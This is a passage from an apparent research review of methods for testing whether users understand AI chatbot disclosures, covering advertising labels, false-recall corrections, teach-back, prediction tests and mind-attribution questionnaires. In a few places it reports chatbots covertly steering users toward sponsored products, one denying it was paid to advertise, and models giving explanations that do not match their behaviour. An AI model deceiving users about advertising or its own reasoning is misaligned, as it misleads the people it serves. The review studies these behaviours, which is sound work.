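Tang and colleagues told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality and did not mention advertising until late in the questionnaire, so they could see how people interpreted the recommendations without prompting. In the groups that received advertisements, between two thirds and seven eighths of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer thought of them as advertising. One person assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links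 for references and thought the chatbot more credible for including them.

About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop, several times as many as clicked the link. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. People in a conversation apparently expect to get information by asking, so the chatbot's reply to "are you advertising to me?" is part of the disclosure, whether or not the operator planned it. Researchers who test a label should also search the transcripts for such questions and check the answers.

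In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", and the chatbot promoted them. Most people did not detect any steering. When the researchers instructed the model to hide its intent, detection accuracy fell below 10%.

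Tang and colleagues found that half of their participants noticed the label, and even that may be an overestimate. They asked about the link only in the groups that had one, so nobody knows how many people would have claimed to notice a link that wasn't there.

### Recall, and the correction for false recall

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants at the end of their survey what they remembered seeing. One group had seen no disclosure, one had seen an AI label, and one had seen a longer purpose disclosure. The purpose disclosure included the AI label, a warning that the chatbot had been instructed to change the user's opinion, the position it would argue for, and the opening part of its instructions, word for word.

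| What the group saw | What the question was about | Said they had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | AI label | 97.8% (483 of 494) |
| Nothing | AI label | 29.5% (150 of 509) |
| AI label and purpose disclosure | Purpose disclosure | 79.1% (393 of 497) |
| AI label only | Purpose disclosure | 1.4% |

Nearly three in ten people "remembered" a label that they had never seen. Some of the 97.8% may have done the same, and a short calculation removes them. Let r be the share of the labelled group who truly remember the label. All of them say yes. The remaining 1 − r do not remember it, but a fraction f of them say yes anyway. So

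observed share = r + (1 − r) × f

and solving for r gives

r = (observed share − f) / (1 − f)

If f is the rate in the group that saw nothing, then

r = (0.978 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) = 0.683 / 0.705 ≈ 0.97

True recall of the label was therefore about 97%. For the purpose disclosure, the same calculation gives (0.791 − 0.014) / (1 − 0.014), or 79%, which is almost the same as the raw figure.

The correction assumes that people who saw the label and forgot it say yes as often as people who never saw it. Almost everyone in the experiment knew they had been talking to an AI, and some probably inferred that there must have been a label. People who had forgotten the real label could have made the same inference, which supports the assumption. But a vague memory of some card or banner might have made them more likely to say yes. This would hardly change the result here, because true recall would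 still be about 95% even if 60% of those who forgot had said yes.

False recall matters much more when fewer people say yes. About half of Tang and colleagues' labelled group reported noticing the "Sponsored" link. If people falsely remember such links as often as they falsely remember AI labels, the share who actually noticed is only about 30%. This is only an illustration, because the false-recall rate comes from a different label and a different question. False recall also varies a great deal between disclosures, from 29.5% for AI labels to 1.4% for a chatbot's instructions for persuading people. People have probably seen many AI labels elsewhere, but few can have seen such instructions. Researchers therefore need to measure the false-recall rate for each disclosure separately.

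A recall rate of 97% is probably close to the highest any label can achieve, because participants had to stay on the card for ten seconds, the banner remained above and below the chat throughout, and the question came soon afterwards. A company would be misusing this figure if it cited it as evidence that customers remember a line of small print they saw once last month.

When a study includes a recall check, it is safer to estimate the disclosure's effect from everyone who was shown it, including those who forgot it. In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, 58 children saw a disclosure with a sponsored video and 50 did not. Thirty of the 58 could not recall the disclosure afterwards. The average scores for recognising the video as advertising were 3.55 with no disclosure, 4.08 among children who had forgotten it, and 5.13 among those who remembered it. The 58 children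 together averaged about 4.6, which puts the effect at roughly one point. Counting only the children who remembered the disclosure would raise that to 1.6 points, but those children may have been more attentive, and better at spotting advertisements, from the start.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whether their conversation partner had been trying to influence them. On a seven-point scale, the group shown the purpose disclosure scored 0.73 points higher than the group shown only the AI label. The share who reported seeing the purpose disclosure was 77.7 percentage points higher in the first group. Dividing 0.73 by 0.777 gives an estimated effect of 0.94 points on people who recalled the disclosure because they had seen it. Unlike the 0.73-point difference, this estimate is valid only if the disclosure had no effect on people who didn't recall it. That is doubtful, because people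 can keep a belief after forgetting where they got it.

### Whether people know what a label means

The same questions show why measuring recall is not enough. Almost everyone who saw the AI label remembered it, but it did not significantly change their answers about whether the chatbot was trying to influence them, a subject the label did not cover.

*How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* found a similar split among viewers aged 12 to 16. It compared three versions of a sponsored video: one with no disclosure, one with a disclosure that identified the video as advertising, and one with a disclosure that also explained the intent. Both disclosures made viewers more likely to recognise the advertising, with no significant difference between them. But viewers understood the persuasive intent best when the disclosure explained it. If the researchers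 had asked only whether the video was an advertisement, they would have found no significant benefit from adding the explanation.

The share of people who recognise an advertisement with a disclosure also depends on how many would have recognised it without one. *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, a study of 3,149 students in grades 10 to 12, found that 65% recognised the advertising with no disclosure, 69% with a partial disclosure and 80% with a full one. The formula for false recall is useful here too, but its meaning changes because the 65% were right. (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) is 0.43, so the full disclosure closed about 43% of the gap between unaided and perfect recognition. The partial disclosure closed about 13%.

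A disclosure could also raise recognition by making people suspicious of everything. To detect this, researchers need material to which the label does not apply. *Adolescents' perceptions of the credibility of informational content* included texts with and without a native advertisement, one that imitates the content around it. When the text contained one, 82% of boys and 85% of girls identified it, but 36% of boys and 47% of girls also said that a text without one was an advertisement. After correction for these false identifications, the rates are 72% for boys and 73% for girls, so the girls' small lead came from calling texts advertisements more often. A test of identity disclosure could likewise include some conversations with human staff.

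### The mortgage experiment

*Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007) reports the most thorough test of a written disclosure among these precedents. Lacko and Pappalardo, who worked for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, tested whether borrowers understood the forms that lenders had to give them. They recruited 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage, in 12 places across the country. Half received the current forms, and half received a prototype that the researchers had designed from scratch. Everyone then answered questions about two hypothetical loans, including which was cheaper, how much the borrower would owe at closing, and whether there was a penalty for repaying early.

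People answered 61% of the questions correctly with the current forms and 80% with the prototype. The prototype helped more with complicated loans, where scores rose from 56% to 78%, than with simple ones, where they rose from 66% to 82%. Borrowers from prime lenders and from subprime lenders, which serve people with weaker credit, scored almost the same on the current forms and improved about equally with the prototype.

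The results for individual questions are more instructive than the averages. With the current forms, 87% of participants could not find the total up-front cost, compared with 22% with the prototype. But with either form, 30% missed a large balloon payment (a lump sum due at the end of the loan), even though the prototype highlighted it. The current forms stated that a borrower "may" have to pay a penalty for repaying early. Two thirds of the people who read them did not realise that the loan carried a penalty if they refinanced with another lender within two years, and a third did not realise that it might. "AI can make mistakes" is similarly vague, so it would be worth testing whether users think it applies to the answer they are reading.

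Participants could look at the forms while they answered, so wrong answers showed that they could not find or understand the information, not that they had forgotten it. A test of a chatbot disclosure can distinguish misunderstanding from forgetting by leaving the text on the screen for a randomly chosen half of the participants. If both halves do badly, the wording is the problem. If only the half without the text does badly, people understood the disclosure but forgot it, and a reminder may help.

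The method carries over less well in one respect, because a chatbot, unlike a mortgage form, can go on to contradict its own disclosure. It may tell a user on the first screen that it has no memory of earlier conversations, then write twenty minutes later that it has missed their chats. A comprehension test straight after the disclosure would not measure the effect of that later message, so researchers should test some participants then and others after a conversation of realistic length.

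### Asking people to restate the disclosure

People can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and such questions can detect only the misunderstandings that the researcher thought of. Medicine has long used a more open test, because doctors and researchers need patients' informed consent. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed studies of patients' comprehension and found that patients had a limited understanding of even the basic components of consent.

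Clinicians tend to overestimate how well they check people's understanding. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff reported that they confirm participants' understanding. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, which the study cites, found that nobody did so in nearly 83% of them. Most of the staff checked understanding by asking whether the participant had any questions, which is a poor test because people who have misunderstood something often don't know there is anything to ask about. Asking people whether they understood is not much better. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, found a discrepancy between how well patients thought they had understood and how well they actually had.

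The alternative is teach-back, in which the patient explains the information in their own words and the clinician corrects any mistakes. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that a meta-analysis of ways to improve surgical consent found that interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appear to work better than others. Few clinicians use teach-back, however. The review cites a 2021 survey in which 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back.

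Teach-back improves understanding as well as testing it, which complicates experiments. If a researcher corrects participants' mistakes and then measures their beliefs, the result reflects both the disclosure and the correction. Even without correction, asking people to explain the message makes them think harder about it than they would outside the study. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of the notice alone should ask for the restatement once, after the belief questions, and not correct mistakes until the study is over. A company that wants its users to understand could build teach-back into the product by having the chatbot ask "so what will I know about you next week?" and respond to the answer. That would be a new disclosure and would need its own test.

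### Scoring open answers

Researchers have to decide whether "it's got a bad memory" is an adequate restatement of "I don't remember our earlier conversations". They usually list beforehand the points a good answer must contain. For this disclosure, an answer might need to say that the chatbot can't use earlier conversations and that it can use the current one. Merely repeating the disclosure's wording should get no credit. At least two coders then score the answers independently, without knowing which disclosure each participant saw.

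How far the coders agree indicates whether the scores depend on who did the scoring. Hübner and colleagues report agreement of 99.2% on the Holsti index, which for two coders who score the same answers is simply the share on which they agree. Simple agreement can flatter coders, however. Suppose two coders each mark 90% of answers as adequate, and they agree on 90% of the answers. If they had marked at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts this:

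kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

By the usual conventions that is only moderate agreement. (The formula has the same form as the correction for false recall, with chance agreement in place of false recall.)

Tang and colleagues did not calculate agreement between coders, explaining that the coders had all been closely involved in writing the codes. Two of them developed 64 codes from the data, and the first author then used these to code all the open answers, discussing unclear cases with a colleague. This is a reasonable way to discover what people think about chatbot advertising. It gives weaker support for counts, such as the 26 participants who named manipulation as a drawback, because another coder might have counted 20 or 35.

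They also had GPT-4o classify some answers as yes or no. A language model can score thousands of answers cheaply and without fatigue, but researchers should score a random sample from every group by hand and compare the results with the model's. A model that gives too much credit to answers echoing the disclosure would inflate the score of whichever group read it, and an overall agreement figure could hide that error.

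### Transfer questions

A user may restate a disclosure accurately without seeing what it implies. In another consent study, *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, people answered eleven factual questions and one that required an inference. Those who watched a video answered 91% of the factual questions correctly, and those who read a document answered 89%. On the inferential question, 35% of the video group and 36% of the document group answered correctly.

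The median total scores of 11 and 10 out of 12 look excellent because eleven of the twelve questions tested facts. The test had only one inferential question, so it is hard to know whether people generally failed to draw inferences or that question was unusually difficult or badly worded. A test of an AI disclosure should include several inferential questions, with results reported separately from those for the factual questions.

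Good transfer questions describe a situation in which the disclosure makes a practical difference. For the shopping assistant set up to favour the retailer's own brands, a researcher might ask, "The assistant recommends the shop's own kettle. How much does this tell you about whether it is the best kettle for the money?" The researcher should also include questions where the disclosure makes no difference, such as whether the assistant is likely to be right about the shop's opening hours, because users who have become suspicious of everything will get those wrong. The control group has to answer the same questions, since many people would distrust a shop's assistant even without the disclosure.

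### Prediction tests

If an AI's self-disclosure is true and users have understood it, they should predict the AI's behavior better than a control group. Recent research has applied this test to one type of self-disclosure, a model's explanation of its own answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models short descriptions and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for instance whether a patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, then saw a similar case that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age, and guessed what the first model would answer. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. There were 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors. Because a predictor that is usually right already has little room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

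normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This is the false-recall formula with accuracy in place of recall. The explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, depending on the model. They helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average was 6%.

Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although a user who believed its explanation would have expected it to let the car continue again.

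Mayne and colleagues also checked whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much. When they replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. They emphasise that models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests some self-knowledge, but the substitutes still provided around nine tenths of the benefit. The predictors apparently learned mostly how a reasonable judge would think about such cases, and only a little that was specific to the model.

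These predictors were language models, and people may not use explanations in the same way. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 volunteers. Each saw a yes-or-no question and the answer given by a "robot" (GPT-4), then predicted how the robot would answer a variation of the question, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?" In a second phase, participants also saw the robot's explanation.

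Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but with about 700 predictions in each phase, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly −3 to +7 points even if every prediction is treated as independent. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If these results hold up in larger studies, explanations mainly make people feel that they understand the model. But part of the rise may have come from practice, since no control group did the second phase without explanations.

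Hong and Roth also gave the task to two AI judges. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. On the questions that people had also answered, an AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Researchers therefore can't substitute a language model for people when testing what users learn from a disclosure.

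The volunteers also wrote down their reasons, which help explain the scores. People did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, but made mistakes when it contained a vivid detail irrelevant to the robot's next answer. One volunteer, whose explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that the robot would judge police work dangerous. Written reasons can also show when a correct yes-or-no prediction was a lucky guess.

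To apply a prediction test to a disclosure such as "I don't remember our earlier conversations", a researcher would show the disclosure to a random half of the participants, describe a dozen new conversations to everyone, ask them to predict what the chatbot will do in each, and compare the predictions with what it does. The researcher should run each conversation several times, because a model that answers the same question differently on different days is partly unpredictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that for one of their models, even a perfect predictor could have achieved a normalised gain of only 78%.

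If users forecast the chatbot's behaviour poorly, they may have misunderstood the disclosure, or the disclosure may have been false. For example, if the chatbot says it carries no information from one conversation to the next but actually does, the users who understood the disclosure best will make the worst forecasts. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by marking each forecast twice, once against the disclosure and once against the chatbot's behaviour.

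The test also works only for disclosures with consequences that users can observe. "I can make mistakes" doesn't indicate which answers will be wrong, so it gives people little to forecast with. "I have no feelings" gives them even less. A chatbot could write that it is lonely whether or not it had feelings, so a user's forecast of its next message reveals almost nothing about whether they think it has them.

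## Measuring how far people see an AI as human or as having a mind

Researchers have to ask users whether they think a chatbot has feelings, usually with questionnaires that psychologists and roboticists wrote before ChatGPT existed. Some of these measure how human a machine seems. Others measure mind attribution, the part of anthropomorphism that concerns mental capacities such as intending, remembering or suffering. The two can differ, since a person may find a chatbot's manner very human and still think it feels nothing.

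### The main questionnaires

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published the Godspeed questionnaire in 2009 for people who had just met a robot. It has separate scales for anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Each item is a pair of opposites rated from 1 to 5, and a participant's score on a scale is the average of its items. The anthropomorphism pairs are fake–natural, machinelike–humanlike, unconscious–conscious, artificial–lifelike, and moving rigidly–moving elegantly. This scale takes under a minute and suits comparisons between two versions of one system. But only one of its pairs is about a mental capacity, so the score mostly reflects how natural the system seems.

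The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, or IDAQ, measures a trait of the person who answers it. Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley published it in 2010. People rate from 0 to 10 how far, for example, a television set experiences emotions, the ocean has consciousness, or the average computer has a mind of its own. Fifteen such ratings add up to a score between 0 and 150. (Fifteen more questions, about properties such as usefulness, don't count towards it.)

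The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) measures people's general tendency to attribute human-like qualities to nonhuman things, including the ocean. A disclosure about one chatbot should not change that tendency, so the IDAQ is a poor measure of whether the disclosure worked. It is more useful when given before the disclosure, either to check whether people with high scores respond differently or to make the estimate of the disclosure's main effect more precise.

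Mind-perception inventories list mental capacities and ask how far a particular being has each one. Researchers disagree about how to group the capacities. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and God, and found two dimensions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes these as agency, which includes planning, self-control and communication, and experience, which includes pain, pleasure and hunger. In 2017 Kara Weisman and colleagues had people rate beings on 40 capacities and found three dimensions: body (such as hunger), heart (such as embarrassment) and mind (such as remembering). Part of the disagreement probably comes from the method, because dimensions found by comparing many beings describe how those beings differ, while dimensions found by rating a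 single being describe which capacities people think go together.

The choice matters for a chatbot because hunger and embarrassment both count as experience in the two-part scheme. Almost nobody thinks a chatbot gets hungry, but quite a few people may wonder whether it can feel hurt. Averaging the two beliefs would hide much of any change in the second.

### What Cronbach's alpha does and does not show

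Studies that average several items usually report Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. It rises when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. If the items have similar spreads, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With five items and an average correlation of 0.3, alpha is 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, just below the 0.7 that many researchers treat as acceptable. A high alpha means that slips and quirks on single items largely cancel out. Random error in the scores makes a real effect look smaller in standard deviations, so a more reliable scale saves money by reducing the number of participants needed to detect it. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, a study using the five-item scale needs about one and a half times (1/0.68) as many participants as a study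 using a perfectly reliable scale.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. Forty items with the same average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.94, though the individual items are no better. A high alpha also does not show that the items measure one thing. Suppose 20 of the 40 items concern thinking and the other 20 concern feeling. If items correlate at 0.6 within each set and at zero across sets, the average correlation is 0.29 and alpha is again 0.94. A researcher who saw only that alpha might average the two sets and lose the distinction between thinking and feeling, which matters most for a disclosure about feelings.

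Alpha also can't show that a scale measures what it is named for. Five questions about whether a chatbot is friendly, kind, pleasant, nice and warm would have a high alpha but would be a poor measure of belief in its consciousness. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, chose ten items that they expected to give different results and reported each one separately, and a low alpha would not be a fault in items like those.

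### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a mind inventory to test whether descriptions of AI change what people believe about it. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults who said they knew little about AI. A randomly chosen quarter watched no video, and the rest watched one of three videos. Each video was under five minutes long, and all three had the same narrator and largely the same introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data.

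The machine video explained how a model repeatedly predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses and gave tips for writing requests. The companion video described language models as "social and intelligent beings" and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". (The three follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by its mechanism, by its purpose, and by beliefs and intentions.)

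Everyone then rated how capable current language models are of 40 things, from 1 for "not at all capable" to 7 for "highly capable". Chen and colleagues took 34 of these from Weisman's inventory. They had dropped six others, including pain and guilt, after eight pilot participants thought there were too many items about sensing and feeling. They used factor analysis to group items whose ratings rose and fell together, and called the groups cognitive, emotional and physiological.

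| Average rating (1–7) | All 40 capacities | Cognitive | Emotional | Physiological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion video | 2.76 | 5.00 | 2.15 | 1.14 |
| Other three groups together | 2.40 | 4.47 | 1.62 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each but did not change physiological ratings. The overall difference was 0.36, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.4 judging by the published confidence intervals. Companion viewers also rated language models as more human-like on a single question (2.62 against 2.15).

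The machine and tool videos did not significantly lower mind attribution, but they changed other answers. People who watched either video felt more confident than the no-video group that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. Tool viewers trusted language models' output more than companion viewers did, and machine viewers felt more positive about the models than the no-video group did. Watching any video also made people more confident in their capacity ratings, including people whose ratings had hardly changed.

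The group names fit their items only loosely. "Having thoughts" and "having intentions" fell into the emotional group, while "knowing things" fell into the cognitive one. The three groups accounted for 46% of the variation in the ratings, so more than half was specific to single items or random. Chen and colleagues had registered a plan to use Weisman's categories but later switched to their own. A study of a disclosure should therefore report the ratings for the capacities the disclosure names, not only the group averages.

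In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half contradicted themselves, including both right and wrong answers. In one answer, Theta said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there. The researchers measured reliance by whether participants chose the same answer as Theta.

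In the second study, the companion video again raised mind attribution, and the effect did not differ significantly from the one measured nine months earlier. Participants rated only ten capacities this time. For the five "emotional" ones, the researchers chose free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness because they expected these to matter more for reliance than items such as feeling happy. The study therefore did not measure beliefs about whether the model has feelings in the everyday sense.

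The videos did not significantly change overall reliance. Participants in every group agreed with Theta 74% to 77% of the time. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85% when an answer was consistent to 62% when it contradicted itself. Among people who had seen the machine video, it fell further, from 87% to 57%. The machine video seems to have made people more alert to contradictions, but it had no apparent effect on mind attribution, so a researcher who measured only mind attribution would have missed this change.

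Using Theta also affected the ratings. Companion viewers who rated the cognitive capacities after answering the questions gave them 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who rated them before. The researchers had not specified this analysis in advance, and the evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.042). Still, if a few minutes with an unreliable AI can undo much of a promotional video's effect, a test given straight after a disclosure may be a poor measure of what users believe after a week of use.

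### What the asymmetry means for disclaimers

These results are too weak to show that people easily come to believe that machines have minds, or that disclaimers can't remove that belief.

Most participants had little such belief to remove. Outside the companion group, the emotional ratings averaged about 1.6 on a scale that starts at 1, so because of this floor effect even a perfect disclaimer could have lowered them by only about 0.6 points. The cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall, but they included doing computations and knowing things, and an explanation of next-word prediction gives people no obvious reason to deny that a language model can compute.

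The machine video also contained no statement that language models lack feelings, so it tested a change of subject rather than a capacity disclosure. The study did not rule out a real fall, either. Based on the published averages, the machine and tool groups combined scored about 2.38, against 2.44 for the group without a video. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.25 points, about two thirds the size of the companion effect, to a rise of 0.13.

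The people who most need a disclaimer were nearly absent. Only four of the 470 participants used Replika, a well-known companion app, even once a month, and 369 had never heard of it. The user who thinks her chatbot cares about her may start far above 1.6, so a disclaimer has more to correct in her case. (Ratings by long-term companion users need studies of their own.)

The asymmetry suggests that a disclaimer might be useful after someone has heard the companion message. Peters points out that Replika's owners market it as an "empathetic friend" while a help page states that it "is not a sentient being". A customer probably sees the advertisement first and may never open the help page. To test whether the denial undoes the advertisement's effect, a researcher could show everyone the companion video and then show a random half the denial. By Lehr's rule, detecting a denial that reversed the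 whole effect would take about 90 people per group, and detecting one that reversed half of it would take about 350.

### Humanlike design across countries

These beliefs can come from messages about AI and from the AI's own behaviour. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, most of them Google employees, studied the effect of behaviour in two experiments published in December 2025. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food, then rated it on ten five-point items.

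For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,100 people in ten countries and didn't vary the chatbot. Counting the two points nearest the human end of each scale, about 68% rated it as humanlike, 78% as empathetic, 75% as conscious and 90% as intelligent. The humanlike rating averaged 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

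In the second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of an AI. Two versions had a human emoji, a local equivalent of the name Alex, an informal tone and uneven response times. The other two had a robot emoji and steady, neutral delivery. In each pair, one version was warm, empathetic and curious about the user, and the other was factual and focused on the task.

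The version with both humanlike features scored 0.39 points higher on the humanlike item than the version with neither. Each feature alone added about 0.2 points. Ratings of warmth, empathy, personality, feelings, morality and having a soul also rose. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

This pattern is strange if participants meant their answers literally, because a being with feelings would have to be conscious. They may have rated "feelings" by how much emotion the text expressed, or taken "conscious" to mean alert and responsive, which even the plainest version was.

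The abstract reports that humanlike design increased anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled. But the rise on the humanlike item was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan. This doesn't show that the countries differ. With about 100 people per version in each country, a comparison would detect the overall effect (d of about 0.32) about 63% of the time. Even if the effect were identical everywhere, we would expect significant results in about four of the six countries, which is close to the three observed.

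The researchers also measured trust with a game. Participants had 100 points, worth real money, and could send some to the AI. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the AI decided how much to return. People sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, and an equivalence test ruled out differences larger than a d of 0.2. But they wrote more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25). In exploratory results by country, Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with the humanlike design but not the warm conversation. So a disclosure that made a chatbot seem less human would not necessarily make people trust it less.

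### When a high rating is not a belief

**Items that repeat the disclosure.** A low rating for a capacity that the notice denied may only show that the participant remembers the notice. Chen and colleagues tested for this by removing the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned. The effect remained, so the viewers had drawn conclusions beyond the script. But they could still have guessed what the researchers expected, particularly since the instructions told them to answer from experience and from what they had just learned in the video. A study of a disclaimer could use the same check. If the notice denies sadness, the questionnaire could ask about loneliness, worry and enjoyment. It should also include capacities the notice gives no reason to doubt, such as doing computations.

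**Figurative language.** People say that a slow laptop is thinking. A participant who gives a language model 6 out of 7 for "remembering things" may mean that it stores text, which could be true. Chen and colleagues' machine video explained that a mechanism called attention helps a model "pay attention" to clues in a sentence, and "paying attention" was one of the 40 capacities. Viewers who understood this had a good reason to rate the model highly on that item, which could have hidden a small fall in literal mind attribution. The check for repeated wording covered only the companion video. One remedy is to have participants rate a calculator, a dog and a person on the same items. Someone who gives the calculator 5 for remembering is using the word loosely, and the researcher can look at how much higher they rate the chatbot.

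Besides conformity and play, Peters lists other attitudes that a rating scale would record as belief. A member of an online Replika community might call the chatbot conscious to show loyalty to the group. Peters compares this with American conservatives who said in a survey that Barack Obama was the Antichrist but didn't act as though they believed it. Another user might treat the chatbot as conscious in case it is, without judging that it is. There are also in-between cases, in which someone sincerely professes a belief that the rest of their thinking does not reflect.

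Peters suggests that people are committed to a claim if they use it in their reasoning and keep it when they meet evidence against it. Researchers could ask participants, for example, whether deleting the chatbot would harm it, or how they would respond if its developer explained how it worked. A user who is only being cautious might answer the first question as a believer would, so it is worth also asking directly, "Do you think this is true, or do you act as if it were true to be on the safe side?"

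Scales built for robots can include an item rating movement from rigid to elegant, which researchers have to drop or reword for a text chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that the older scales come from a time when machines' limits were much more obvious, and that they emphasise things users don't think about. When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of their participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its understanding of their perspective and 22% its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, though 75% had attributed it to the chatbot on the rating scale.

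This is a good reason to add open questions, but not to drop the question about consciousness. The researchers asked what gave people the impression of talking to a human, so people described cues. A person might notice only that the conversation flows well and conclude from this that the chatbot is conscious. The exact percentages should also be read with some caution, because agreement between two human coders was low, with an average kappa of 0.28 across the 38 categories.

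People also tend to rate a chatbot as more humanlike when it is friendlier. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 people, mostly students, rated the combinations. Perceived human-likeness was 1.3 points out of 7 higher at maximal warmth than at minimal warmth, while competence had no significant effect on it. Trust depended mainly on competence. A disclaimer that makes a chatbot sound colder could therefore lower its human-likeness score without changing anyone's belief about its mind. A language model's prose is often humanlike, so a high score may be accurate, and researchers shouldn't treat every drop as an improvement.

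**Differences between cultures.** The higher ratings in Indonesia or Nigeria may reflect different beliefs about AI, but people in some countries also choose the ends of rating scales more readily, and words such as "conscious" and "soul" don't have exact equivalents in every language. The dimensions of perceived mind may also work differently across cultures. Freire and colleagues describe research on robots by Nicolas Spatola and colleagues, in which belief in spirits in objects and nature was associated with attributing thought but not emotion to robots among East Asian participants, and emotion but not thought among Western participants.

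These problems mostly affect comparisons between countries. If researchers randomly assign a disclosure within one country, both groups share a language and habits of answering, so the difference between them is easier to interpret. The translated notice must still mean the same as the original, which researchers can check with the restating test. Children need simpler items as well as a suitable translation.

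### Scoring the AI's text instead of its readers

Some researchers look for humanlike language in what the AI writes. This is cheaper than recruiting participants for every new model, but it measures what might cause a belief rather than the belief itself.

Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, asked 350 Americans to mark what seemed human in AI-written replies and then rewrite the replies to seem less human. Two people read each of 700 replies, and in about 80% of cases at least one found something human. Readers marked explicit claims to have a body or a past, but also politeness, advice, and factual or grammatical errors, which they expected a machine not to make.

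Some of the phrases that readers cut were disclaimers. One reader deleted "I am not designed to diagnose", and another deleted "I am only fluent in English", apparently because a system that assesses its own abilities seems to have a self. Expressions of uncertainty, even "Confidence: 100%", had a similar effect because they suggested that the system could consider whether it was right. "I don't have feelings" is also a statement by the system about itself, so it too could make a chatbot seem more like a person. Sharma and Bajaj found that a denial of consciousness made a chatbot seem more human-like, which is consistent with this.

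Cheng and colleagues' task encouraged people to find something to cut. A reader can also think that a phrase sounds human without believing that a mind produced it. Other participants added disclaimers to make the text less human, usually without using "I", as in "AI systems cannot vote". An experiment could compare "I don't have feelings" with "This system does not have feelings" and measure readers' beliefs after each.

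In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) automated the scoring of AI replies for 14 behaviours, such as claiming a personal history, expressing emotion, showing empathy and using "I". One language model played the user in 960 conversations with each of four AI systems from 2024, and each conversation contained five replies from the system. Three other models checked every reply for each behaviour except the use of "I", which was counted directly. A behaviour was recorded as present if at least two of the three models detected it.

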